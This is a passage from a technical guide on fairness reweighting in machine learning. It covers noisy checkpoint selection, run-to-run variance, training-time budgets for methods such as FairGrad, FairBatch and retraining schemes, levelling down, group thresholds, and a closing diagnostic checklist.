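| CelebA | 6.90, 6.76 | 6.82, 6.80 | 6.32, 6.31 | Group DRO | Group DRO |
| UTKFace | 2.58, 2.26 | 2.64, 2.34 | 2.18, 2.44 | Group DRO | Ordinary |
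| FairFace | 0.87, 0.87 | 1.70, 1.44 | 1.64, 0.60 | Ordinary | Group DRO |
| Facet | 4.89, 4.31 | 4.46, 3.78 | 4.09, 4.08 | Group DRO | RandAugment |
| HAM10000 | 5.30, 4.11 | 4.63, 4.99 | 4.33, 4.98 | Group DRO | Ordinary |
| Fitz17k | 3.01, 2.92 | 2.52, 2.51 | 3.55, 1.92 | RandAugment | Group DRO |
| Waterbirds | 2.87, 2.87 | 3.76, 3.14 | 4.05, 2.02 | Ordinary | Group DRO |

The method with the smallest gap changes on six of the seven datasets. The rules that consider both groups lowered the gap in 16 of the 21 comparisons and raised it in three. They reduced overall performance by at most 1.4 points.

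Results on HAM10000 show how selection can distort the evaluation of a reweighting method. With ordinary training, choosing the model by distance instead of overall performance reduced the gap from 5.30 to 4.11 points without lowering overall performance. Group DRO's gap of 4.33 points therefore looks like an improvement only if the ordinary model is chosen by overall performance. A comparison between a reweighted model and an unweighted one should give both the same number of candidates and select them with equal care.

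Many of the differences in the table are small, however, and some of the changes in ranking are probably chance.

### The luck of the smallest gap

Suppose the validation set contains 200 positives from each group, and the model finds 80% of them in both. Each measured true positive rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/200}=0.028$, and the gap between them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}=0.04$$

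If 100 checkpoints all had a true gap of 0.05 and their measurement errors were independent, around ten would have a measured gap of 0.01 or less, and the smallest measured gap would probably be exactly zero. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest measured gap would then make the model look perfectly fair, although it was no fairer than the other 99. FairGrad's procedure produces 100 candidates with only 20 combinations of settings.

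The errors are not independent, because all checkpoints are evaluated on the same validation examples and neighboring ones make mostly the same predictions. This makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise, but if two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the positives in each group, the difference between their measured gaps still has a standard error of about 0.03. The shared errors don't affect the ranking, but they shift every measured gap in the same direction.

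For 13 methods, Tan and colleagues checked whether the model chosen on validation data stayed in the same category on test data, such as better than the baseline for both groups. Just over half of all selections did. RandAugment's selections matched on all seven datasets, group DRO's on four, and those of two other methods on only two.

Averaging each checkpoint's gap with those of its neighbors removes some of the noise, provided the run is not swinging between very different models. It also helps to treat all checkpoints within one standard error of the smallest gap as tied, because the data do not support a finer distinction, and to keep the most accurate of them. In the invented table, the smallest gap is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.04, so every checkpoint with a gap of up to 0.05 is tied. These are checkpoints 3, 4 and 5, and checkpoint 3 is kept because it is the most accurate.

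### Variation between runs

Repeating the training adds a further source of variation. For ordinary training of a ResNet-18, Tan and colleagues report these means and standard deviations of the gap over five runs:

| Dataset | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.76 ± 0.34 |
| UTKFace | 2.26 ± 0.64 |
| Facet | 4.31 ± 1.13 |
| Fitz17k | 2.92 ± 1.14 |
| HAM10000 | 4.11 ± 2.08 |

On HAM10000, the gap in a single run could easily be 2 points or 6. Part of this spread comes from measurement, because the test set has only about 1,000 images, of which roughly 14% show malignant lesions. With a standard deviation of 2.08, two methods would need about 35 runs each for a one-point difference between their mean gaps to be twice its standard error. Five runs are too few to establish most of the rankings on this dataset.

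Even after a clear improvement, the spread between runs can be large relative to the remaining unfairness. In Maheshwari and Perrot's test on UTKFace, FairGrad reduced the demographic-parity level for gender predictions to .0111, but the standard deviation over five runs was .0064, more than half of that value.

Choosing the best of several seeds is another selection among checkpoints and requires the same caution. To evaluate a procedure, one should fix the selection rule in advance, apply it separately to each seed, and report the mean and spread. One may deploy the model from the best seed, but its validation gap will tend to be smaller than its gap on new data.

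An unbiased estimate of the chosen model's disparity requires a test set that was used for neither reweighting nor selection. Data used to update the multipliers are unsuitable even if the network never trained on them, because the procedure pushes the measured gap on those examples toward zero. Ideally, the data are split into four parts, for training, updating the multipliers, selecting a model and testing. If a small group has too few members for this, the same data can be used for updating the multipliers and selecting a model, although the selection will be less reliable. The test set must still be kept separate. If someone picks another checkpoint because the test gap was disappointing, the test set has become a second validation set, and the next estimate needs new data.

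## Estimating and reducing the cost in training time

Each additional seed or setting requires another full run, so a procedure that is practical to run once may take too long to run fifteen times. Retraining schemes take far longer than ordinary training. A single-run scheme adds little time to each epoch, though it may need more epochs.

### Counting the trainings

If one training takes time $c$, a retraining scheme with $T$ rounds, $S$ settings and $K$ seeds takes

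$$S\,K\,(T+1)\,c$$

For the MNIST network in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, each training took 10,000 steps of 50 images, or about eight passes through the 60,000 training images. A single setting and seed required 101 trainings, one of the initial unweighted model and 100 after reweighting, for a total of 1.01 million steps, or about 840 passes.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues can take twice as long per round, because checking whether to stop requires another training run. Fairlearn's default maximum of 50 rounds can therefore mean about 100 training runs, although the worked example mentioned earlier stopped after 29.

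More machines allow different settings and seeds to run at the same time, but the rounds within each run must still happen in order, because each round uses the disparity from the round before. If one training takes a day, 20 rounds take 20 days on any number of machines. The grid search of Agarwal and colleagues avoids this by fixing all its multipliers in advance, so every model can be trained at once.

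For a single-run scheme, two smaller factors replace $T+1$: how much longer each epoch takes and how many more epochs the run needs. Published timings usually cover only the time per epoch.

### Measured times for logistic regression

Roh and colleagues timed FairBatch against several other methods, including Jiang and Nachum's method and AdaFair, a boosting method that Iosifidis and Ntoutsi published in 2019. Before adding each model, AdaFair raises the weights of examples that the current ensemble misclassifies or treats unfairly. The total weight on each combination of group and label changed in a similar way in AdaFair and FairBatch, but AdaFair had to train a new model for each change in the weights, while FairBatch needed only another epoch.

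These are the times in seconds for logistic regression under equal opportunity:

| Dataset | No weights | Fixed reweighing | FairBatch | Jiang and Nachum | AdaFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5.7 | 17.2 | 5.3 | 208.5 | 294.3 |
| COMPAS | 6.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 94.1 | 215.4 |
| AdultCensus | 23.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 | 558.3 | 791.6 |

Jiang and Nachum's method took 12 to 40 times as long as FairBatch, and AdaFair took 17 to 72 times as long. Roh and colleagues give a larger range for AdaFair, 22.5 to 96, which seems to be a ratio of epochs. FairBatch takes about 1.5 times as long per batch as ordinary training, so a ratio of epochs overstates how much time it saves.

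Differences of a factor of two in this table mean little. FairBatch was faster than unweighted training on COMPAS only because it ran for 100 epochs and the unweighted model ran for 300. Training with fixed weights requires no extra measurements, yet it took three times as long as unweighted training on one dataset and less than half as long on another.

The difference in training time between Jiang and Nachum's retraining method and FairBatch was largest under demographic parity on the synthetic data, where their method took 16,000 epochs and FairBatch took 450. The disparities were almost the same, .042 and .040. An unweighted model took 400 epochs, so the retraining method used as many epochs as training 40 unweighted models.

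Under equalized odds, the slower method sometimes achieved more. Each cell gives the number of epochs, followed by the disparity:

| Dataset | No weights | FairBatch | Jiang and Nachum | AdaFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400, .115 | 400, .038 | 8,800, .026 | 22,400, .029 |
| COMPAS | 300, .239 | 100, .052 | 9,000, .063 | 9,600, .066 |
| AdultCensus | 300, .056 | 500, .036 | 3,300, .027 | 7,800, .038 |

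On the synthetic data and AdultCensus, retraining left about a quarter to a third less disparity than FairBatch, a difference larger than the variation between seeds. It took 7 to 22 times as many epochs. For logistic regression this adds a few minutes, but it would be hard to justify for a network that takes days to train.

### What FairGrad adds to an epoch

FairGrad reuses the predictions and losses that ordinary training already computes for each batch, so its extra work is small. Maheshwari and Perrot timed an epoch with and without it:

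| Model and data | Parameters | Ordinary, seconds | FairGrad, seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Adult | 106 | 0.277 | 0.307 | 11% |
| 20 layers, Adult | 80,642 | 0.672 | 0.689 | 2.5% |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | 11.2 million | 31.17 | 31.59 | 1.3% |
| BERT, tweets | 109.5 million | 2,246 | 2,294 | 2.1% |

The increases for the two small models are within the variation between measurements, but those for ResNet18 and BERT are well outside it. Maheshwari and Perrot conclude that the overhead depends on the number of examples and the batch size, not on the model's complexity. Their figures fit this only roughly. Dividing the extra time by the number of batches gives about 1 millisecond per batch for ResNet18 and 8 for BERT, so something besides the number of batches must matter. In either case, the extra time is negligible.

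FairBatch makes each epoch longer because it runs the model on the whole training set again to compare the groups' losses. In a large network, computing gradients takes roughly twice as long as computing predictions, so this extra pass should add about a third to each epoch. Measuring the losses on a sample would take less time but make the comparison noisier.

An increase of 1 or 2% doesn't account for how many epochs a fair model needs or how many settings someone has to try. At Maheshwari and Perrot's 50 epochs per combination of settings, a search over 20 combinations would take 1,000 epochs. For ResNet18, that is 8.8 hours, including seven minutes for FairGrad's extra calculations. FairGrad has only one setting of its own, the step size for its multipliers. A method with three settings of its own, each with three candidate values, multiplies the number of combinations by 27.

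### A benchmark of constrained training

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová et al., 2025) compared several algorithms on the same task, with the same amount of time for each. The task was to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, using 17,917 census records and a small network with two hidden layers. The network did not receive race as a feature, and the constraint allowed the average losses for white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005. The 2026 conference version reports the same main results.

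They tested four algorithms for constrained training:

- ALM, the augmented Lagrangian method, keeps a multiplier for the constraint and adds a penalty on the squared violation. Because the constraint compares group losses, the multiplier in effect reweights the groups.
- SSL-ALM adds a term that keeps the parameters close to a running average of their earlier values.
- Switching subgradient checks the constraint at every step. It reduces the overall loss if the violation is within a tolerance, and otherwise reduces the violation.
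- Stochastic Ghost solves small optimization problems at every step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting the constraint.

The two baselines were ordinary training and training with a fairness penalty from the Fairret library. In the table, the loss and the violation come from validation data after 30 seconds on a laptop, averaged over five runs with the selected settings. The last two columns come from ten runs evaluated on test data. The disparity is the average deviation of the groups' rates under equalized odds.

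| Training | Loss | Violation | Test error | Test disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .406 | .020 | .209 | .155 |
| Fairret penalty | .539 | .004 | .211 | .141 |
| ALM | .445 | .007 | .244 | .114 |
| SSL-ALM | .447 | .007 | .223 | .108 |
| Switching subgradient | .567 | .003 | .212 | .168 |
| Stochastic Ghost | .475 | .015 | .239 | .123 |

The loss started at about 0.7. In 30 seconds, ALM and SSL-ALM achieved about 87% of ordinary training's loss reduction, and switching subgradient achieved 45%. Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromise. SSL-ALM lowered the test disparity by 30% and raised the error by 1.4 percentage points.

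Switching subgradient had the smallest constraint violation but no less disparity than ordinary training. This can happen when scores bunch near the middle. An untrained network, for example, gives everyone a score near 0.5, so both groups have a loss of about 0.69, which satisfies the constraint. The scores from switching subgradient were also bunched near the middle. A fast algorithm that satisfies a constraint on losses may therefore do little to equalize the rates that matter to the people concerned.

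Stochastic Ghost takes a lot of computation because its batch size varies at random. With the published settings, about one step in a hundred needs 1,024 examples or more, and the average batch size is infinite unless the code imposes a limit. It also has the most settings to tune. Kliachkin and colleagues tried 19 combinations five times each, for a total of 95 runs before the final ten. For one setting, the main text lists a different value from the one they selected. The listed value had done much worse in the search, so the test results may understate how well the algorithm can perform.

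A second experiment used records from Virginia, five groups defined by marital status, and a limit of 0.05. After 60 seconds, all four settings of SSL-ALM met the constraints almost exactly, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. A simple penalty did slightly better at its best strength, with a loss of 0.512 and a violation of 0.001, but at three quarters of that strength the violation was 0.030. A multiplier can therefore save tuning time, because it adjusts the strength of the correction during the run.

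The benchmark did not include FairBatch, FairGrad or any retraining scheme. Its times come from a small network on a laptop, so they are a poor guide to how long a large network would take to train.

### Starting each round from the previous model

A retraining scheme can start each later round from the previous round's network instead of from random parameters. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm allows this because it works with any training procedure. If each later round then needs only a fraction $f$ of a full training, the total training time falls from $(T+1)c$ to $(1+fT)c$. With $T=20$ and $f=0.1$, it falls from 21 full trainings to the equivalent of three.

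The final network has then trained for three times as long as an ordinary one, so it has more time to fit the training data perfectly, at which point the weights lose their effect. If a round is too short for the network to finish responding to the new weights before the procedure measures it, the multiplier keeps growing and the correction overshoots. Many training schedules also reduce the learning rate almost to zero, and a network that continues training at that rate will barely respond to new weights.

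Two checks can expose these problems. One is to continue training the unweighted network for as many steps as the reweighted one, which shows how much of the change in disparity came from longer training. The other is to train a network from scratch with the final example weights. If its disparity is much larger than the reweighted network's, the earlier result depended on the path of training as well as the final weights.

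### Fine-tuning a trained network

Someone with a trained network can fine-tune it with a single-run scheme for a few more epochs. In Roh and colleagues' experiments on UTKFace, ordinary fine-tuning took 10 to 20 epochs, and FairBatch took about as many. At the speed measured for FairGrad with ResNet18, 20 epochs take about ten minutes.

Fine-tuning saves the most time when the original training was long, but the network is then also more likely to already fit the training data that fine-tuning reuses. Fine-tuning on new examples reduces that risk. A very short run may also end before the weights have converged, and accuracy may fall, as it did when FairGrad fine-tuned ResNet18.

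Better sampling can also shorten training. Roh and colleagues combined FairBatch with a technique that draws high-loss examples more often within each group. On their synthetic data, this saved about 50 epochs with similar disparity. The technique could hurt training when labels are noisy, because mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers stay fixed, one pass through the data is enough to compute and store the features. ResNet18 produces 512 of them per image, so the features for all of UTKFace take about 50 megabytes. Each round of reweighting then trains 513 parameters instead of 11 million for a yes-or-no prediction.

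Even a retraining scheme takes little time when only the last layer is trained. Jiang and Nachum's method took less than ten minutes on AdultCensus, although stored image features would take longer because there are more of them. The loss is also convex in the last layer's parameters, so FairBatch's guarantee for a single constraint can apply.

The fixed features limit what reweighting can achieve. If the earlier layers never learned to distinguish group B's positives from its negatives, higher weights on the positives will mostly make the classifier approve more people in B, qualified or not. Retraining the whole network could improve the features. Retraining only the last layer also requires data that the rest of the network was not trained on, which is a serious drawback when a group is small.

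### Tuning on part of the data

Trying out step sizes on a fifth of the data makes each epoch about five times as fast. But in the dataset of 1,000 people, a random fifth contains only about 20 of group B's 100 positives. If B's true positive rate is 0.7, the standard error of its estimate rises from 0.046 to 0.10, too large to show which of two reasonable step sizes is better.

The best settings may also differ between the subset and the full data. A network fits a small dataset more easily, so the weights may lose their effect sooner. FairGrad updates its multipliers with every batch, so an epoch on a fifth of the data contains a fifth as many updates. Comparing runs after the same number of updates corrects for this, though the network then sees each example five times as often. A subset is therefore best for ruling out settings that diverge or have no effect, and the full data for choosing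 among the rest.

### A budget for a network that takes two hours

Suppose a network takes two hours to train, and a team wants to try five settings with three seeds each, for a total of 15 runs. The retraining schemes below use 20 rounds unless the table gives another number. The last column assumes 15 machines, one per run.

| Scheme | Hours per run | Machine-hours for 15 runs | Hours until all runs finish |
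|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| FairGrad, 2% more per epoch | 2.04 | 31 | 2 |
| FairBatch, 50% more per epoch | 3 | 45 | 3 |
| FairBatch with twice the epochs | 6 | 90 | 6 |
| Retraining, each round continuing from the last ($f=0.1$) | 6 | 90 | 6 |
| Retraining from scratch | 42 | 630 | 42 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, two trainings per round | 80 | 1,200 | 80 |
| Retraining from scratch, 100 rounds | 202 | 3,030 | 202 |

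A fair comparison also requires the 30 hours of ordinary training, so that the unweighted model has as many candidates as the reweighted one. If the five settings differ only in step size, they can share one unweighted model per seed, which saves 12 trainings, or 24 hours, in a scheme that retrains the network each round. If each round instead continues training the network from the previous round, training three new networks with the final weights as a check adds six hours.

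Retraining only the last layer would take about 8.5 hours in total: six hours to train the full network with three seeds, and 2.5 hours for 15 last-layer runs of ten minutes each.

The team can also search in two stages, trying all five settings with one seed and then running the best one with three new seeds. With retraining from scratch, this takes eight runs and 336 hours instead of 15 runs and 630 hours. The ranking from a single seed may be wrong, so if the top two settings are close, both should go on to the second stage, which adds three runs and 126 hours.

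In the training time needed for the full retraining search, the team could try about 100 settings of FairGrad with three seeds each. It makes sense to start with a single-run scheme and move to retraining only if none of its settings meets the tolerance at an acceptable accuracy on held-out data. But the search should stay well short of 100 settings, because trying more settings makes it more likely that one will show a small validation gap by chance.

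## Checking whether disparity fell and which group bore the cost

When a search produces a model with a small gap on the test set, someone still has to find out how the gap closed. Suppose the test set contains 300 positives from group A and 100 from group B, and three reweighted models all reduce the gap in true positive rates from 20 percentage points to 1:

| Model | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | Missed in A | Missed in B |
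|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | .80 | .60 | 60 | 40 |
| Model 1 | .79 | .78 | 63 | 22 |
| Model 2 | .70 | .69 | 90 | 31 |
| Model 3 | .60 | .59 | 120 | 41 |

The gap alone is not enough to distinguish these three models. Model 1 misses 15 fewer people than the unweighted model. Model 2 finds nine more people in group B but misses 30 more in group A. Model 3 is worse for both groups and misses 61 more people in total.

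### What to report before and after

A useful report gives each group's true and false positive rates for the unweighted and the reweighted model, along with the number of people used to calculate each rate. It also counts the people whose prediction changed. In Model 1, B's gain of 18 might mean that the reweighted model finds 22 people the unweighted model missed but misses four it had found, leaving those four worse off even though their group gained.

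These counts also give the uncertainty. If $c$ of a group's $n$ positives are newly found and $b$ are newly missed, the true positive rate changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of B's gain is 0.048, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.27. Treating the two models' results as independent would give 0.064, which is too large because both models were tested on the same people.

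The bootstrap is simpler for the gap itself. It redraws the test set many times with replacement and recalculates the gap each time. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) did this 1,000 times in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* to test whether software that cleans up noisy chest X-rays changes the equalized-odds gaps of a diagnostic network. Across 36 combinations of medical finding and software, the gap changed significantly eight times between the sexes, 12 times between age groups and never between racial groups. They attribute the last result to large error bars, and some changes by race became significant when they left out the smallest groups. Finding no significant change in a small group may therefore mean only that the test set was too small. The bootstrap interval shows how large a change the data cannot exclude.

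### Missed cases in a simulated minority

*Reweighting is not Harmless*, a simulation study by Ionescu and colleagues, shows how a smaller gap can hide harm. They simulated a disease that affects 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, with group A making up a fifth or half of the population. They ran each of the six combinations 3,000 times, each time simulating 10,000 people, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. The labels were accurate, and the weights came from Kamiran and Calders's fixed formula.

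The cost was highest when A was the minority and had the higher prevalence. These are the results for logistic regression, converted to a population of 10,000:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| People with the disease | 270 | 800 |
| False negative rate, before and after | 30.7%, 36.8% | 41.0%, 38.9% |
| Missed cases, before and after | 83, 99 | 328, 311 |

The gap in false negative rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three quarters of that reduction came from a 6.1-point rise in A's rate, which amounts to 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of A. The total number of missed cases hardly changed, with 16 more in A and 17 fewer in B. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points, so it did not reveal that errors had shifted from B to A.

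The size of the cost depended on the size of the group with the higher prevalence:

| Group with the higher prevalence | Rise in its false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members | Its share of the gap's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a minority (13.5% against 10%) | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| A, half the population (13.5% against 10%) | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
| B, a majority (10% against 7%) | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

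Ionescu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the weights. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, fixed reweighing shifts each group's log-odds toward the log-odds of the overall prevalence. The overall prevalence is close to that of the larger group, so the smaller group's log-odds shift more. The shift was −0.26 for the higher-prevalence minority and −0.07 for the higher-prevalence majority.

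Reweighting also raised the minority's false negative rate in five other classifiers: a regularized logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network with two small hidden layers. The increases ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points, and the neural network's was 5.8 points. The decision tree had almost no gap before reweighting (0.3 points), but reweighting left it with a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

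### What carries over to iterative schemes

Ionescu and colleagues did not test an iterative scheme, but the update formulas suggest that a minority would again move furthest. If A makes up 20% of the population, its positive rate is four times as far from the overall rate as B's, so Jiang and Nachum's rule for demographic parity changes A's multiplier four times as much in the first round. Fixed reweighing only roughly halved the difference in positive rates, from 4.1 to 2.1 points. A scheme that continued until the difference was near zero would lower A's scores further and miss more of A's cases.

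An equal-opportunity scheme would adjust the weights in the same direction here, because the unweighted model found a larger share of A's cases than of B's. A has about a quarter of all cases, so its multiplier would move three times as far as B's. But such a scheme measures the gap it is meant to close, so with the decision tree it would have measured a gap of 0.3 points in the first round and, with any reasonable tolerance, left the weights unchanged.

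The judgment changes if the records miss cases. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors are less likely to screen for or treat in women from racial and ethnic minorities. A group with many undiagnosed cases has a low prevalence in the records, so reweighting raises its predicted risk, which may partly correct the error.

Biased records also distort the before-and-after comparison. Suppose 135 of 1,000 women have the condition but the records show only 70. A model flags 100 women, 60 of whom have a recorded diagnosis. According to the records, it finds 86% of cases and raises 40 false alarms. If 30 of the 40 women counted as false alarms have undiagnosed cases, the model actually finds 67% of cases and raises ten false alarms. No reweighting scheme can detect this error from the recorded labels, so detecting it requires an independent check, such as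 screening a random sample from every group.

### Levelling down

In the simulation, one group's loss came with another's gain, whereas in levelling down the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, compared existing fairness methods for image classifiers, including oversampling, fairness penalties and adversarial training, on 13 attributes of the CelebA photographs. The results were worse than levelling down, because the methods lowered accuracy for both men and women relative to ordinary training, with a larger loss in the group that had been better off. All but one also lowered the true positive rate.

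Their explanation starts from three sources of error: noise in the labels, bias (systematic error) and variance, which is the additional error on new data that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the first two nearly disappear, and the gap between groups is roughly

$$|V_A-V_B|$$

where $V$ is a group's variance. A method that measures disparity on the training data cannot correct this difference deliberately, but it can still shrink the gap by damaging the model. If a coin toss replaces a random fifth of the predictions, true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.82 and 0.74. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and both groups lose.

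Zietlow and colleagues also tested a method that resembles iterative reweighting. After each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data and adds newly generated images of that group to the training set. With four groups defined by gender and label, and 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. The gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Adding generated images without choosing the group adaptively gave a worst-group accuracy of only 61.8%, so the adaptive choice produced nearly all of the gain.

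With 10,000 images and only two groups, men and women, the same remedy raised worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% but widened the gap from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was slightly more accurate for the worse-off group.

More recent results also show losses for both groups. In the image benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the reweighting method group DRO made both groups worse off on five of seven test sets and better off on one. Most of the losses were small. On CelebA, for example, the worse-off group's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.5%. RandAugment, which doesn't use group information, improved results for both groups on all seven test sets.

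Levelling down is not inevitable, since FairDRO raised accuracy on CelebA while narrowing the gap. But a fairness constraint on only the difference between groups does not prevent it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this strict egalitarianism by default, because the methods treat equality as the whole goal even if nobody benefits. The paper shows performance falling in standard examples from the Fairlearn and AIF360 how-to guides, run on the Adult census data. Some of the sample code did not improve fairness even on its own training set. The paper leaves open whether every such fall in performance is levelling down.

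There are several ways to respond. A tolerance above zero removes the need for the last and often most expensive part of the correction. A minimum rate changes the goal itself. Instead of equal true positive rates, the procedure can require at least $\tau$ in every group, with the update

$$\lambda_a\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda_a+\eta\,(\tau-\text{TPR}_a)\}$$

With $\tau=0.75$ and rates of 0.80 and 0.60, B's multiplier rises and A's stays at zero, so nothing in the method is designed to lower A's rate. A classifier that approves everyone would meet this requirement, so training also needs a limit on false positives.

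Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error of its worst-off group and collecting more data for that group. This is sound advice when a correct result for one person takes nothing from anyone else, as in diagnosis. But if a clinic has only 100 places in a treatment program, giving one to a member of B leaves one fewer for A. A lower rate in A then frees places for B, so the case for equal rates is stronger.

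### Would group thresholds have done as well?

A team that has reweighted a network should also try an ordinary model with a separate decision threshold for each group, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed. The two methods sometimes produce the same decisions. The shift of −0.26 in the simulated minority's log-odds, for example, has the same effect as raising that group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.56. Retraining is worthwhile only if it does more than shift the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount.

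Cruz and Hardt (2023) made the largest comparison in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, training 11,000 models on six tabular datasets with up to 2.3 million rows. Each main experiment combined four ordinary model types, including a neural network, with five fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient, the iterative method of Agarwal and colleagues. They tried 50 random settings for each of the 20 combinations.

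Comparing these models directly would be unfair, because some start from better scores and some accept more disparity. Cruz and Hardt therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. For every model, including those trained for fairness, choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy on validation data, and ignore fairness. They call this unprocessing.
2. Keep the single most accurate model.
3. Choose new thresholds for that model at each permitted level of equalized-odds violation, in steps of 0.01, and measure the results on test data.

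On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient was among the best training-time methods, but with boosted trees it took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

The result has limits that matter for neural networks. The winning models in the five main experiments were all boosted trees, and none of the experiments used images or text. In three of the five, a fairness method produced the winning model, so such training can occasionally produce better scores, even if adjusting thresholds then removes the remaining disparity. The supporting theory also requires scores close to the true probabilities. Adjusting thresholds, like retraining only the last layer, cannot improve a network's features.

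The most practical objection to thresholds is that they require each person's group at prediction time, which a lender may not know or may not be allowed to use. Reweighting needs the group only during training, although Jiang and Nachum's models did worse without it at prediction time. Exact equalized odds may also require random decisions for some people, but in an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 removes that need.

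Later evidence on neural networks is mixed. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used 366,825 records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction to predict which patients would drop out early. The table gives the percentage-point difference in false positive rates between Black and white patients, averaged over ten runs.

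| Model | No correction | Fixed reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

The threshold method performed best on the first three models but by far the worst on the network. The iterative method did no better overall than fixed reweighing, which needs only one training run. Wang and colleagues did not try the iterative method on the network because they considered example weights unstable there, though they also used weights when they applied fixed reweighing to the same network.

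They suggest that thresholds failed because the network's scores were close to 0 or 1. But a threshold can still separate 0.98 from 0.99, so this doesn't fully explain the failure. The way they applied the method may also have contributed. Tan and colleagues tested a toolkit called OxonFair on images. It sets group thresholds using validation data, and it reduced the accuracy gap on only one of the four datasets for which they report accuracy. Thresholds take minutes to test on a trained network, so it is sensible to try them.

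All three corrections in the opioid study often narrowed the gap by raising the false positive rate of one group, and sometimes of both. A false positive means an unnecessary intervention for a patient who would have stayed in treatment, so patients may not have been better off even where the gap in the table is small.

### Skin lesions and weights on top of weights

Multiplying one set of weights by another might reduce the disparity that the first leaves. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, with three image networks and a public set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images. They used fixed reweighing by skin type and diagnosis, a second weight that rises with the rarity of an image's exact skin tone, and the product of the two.

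Paxton and colleagues measured the correlation between the number of training images with a similar skin tone and the accuracy on test images of that tone. A value near zero means that people with rare skin tones are at no disadvantage. With ResNet50 and one of their measures of skin tone, the correlation was .85 without weights. It fell to .43 with the first weight and .46 with the second, but was .85 again when the two were multiplied together. They conclude that multiplying the weights overweighted some images and in some cases made fairness worse, although results varied considerably between measures and networks, and each correlation was calculated from a limited number of bins.

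The effective number of examples can reveal this problem before training:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 960 of 1,000 examples have weight 1 and 40 have weight 5, the effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is 687. If a second scheme multiplies those 40 weights by 5 again, the effective sample size falls to 148, and the 40 examples account for more than half of the total weight.

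Results on a small test group establish little, as the same experiment shows. The test set had 1,585 images of the lightest skin type, 12 of the second darkest and four of the darkest. With fixed reweighing, ResNet50's accuracy on the darkest type rose from 25% to 75%, which is two more correct images. MobileNetV2's fell from 50% to 25%, which is one fewer correct image.

Group averages can also hide disparity within a group. Among people with the lightest skin type, the unweighted ResNet50's estimated accuracy fell by about 20% from common skin tones to the rarest. A scheme that measures only differences between skin types cannot correct this drop.

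### A checklist for a finished run

Several of these problems can occur together, so it is worth checking the whole list even after finding one. Each check compares the reweighted model with an unweighted model selected with equal care.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The gap fell and every group's error rate rose | Levelling down | Compare worst-group accuracy with the unweighted model, forbid negative weights, or set a minimum rate |
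| The gap is almost exactly zero and accuracy equals the share of the commoner label | The model gives nearly everyone the same prediction | Look at each group's positive rate |
| Positive rates moved closer together, but the higher-prevalence group has more missed cases | Demographic parity conflicts with a real difference in prevalence | Check the labels, then consider equal opportunity |
| The chosen gap fell and another one grew | The weights act only on the disparity that the procedure measures | Decide which errors matter most and add a constraint for them |
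| The gap is zero on training data and unchanged on held-out data | The network fits its training data perfectly | Stop earlier or add weight decay, and measure disparity on held-out data |
| A multiplier keeps rising and predictions do not change | The weights have lost their effect, or the step size is far too small | Train once with weights ten times as extreme |
| The gap changes sign from round to round | The step size is too large, or no single model is stable | Halve the step size; if the swings stay as large, choose among the checkpoints |
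| One group's loss grows without limit | That group has a negative weight | Log the weights and keep them at zero or above |
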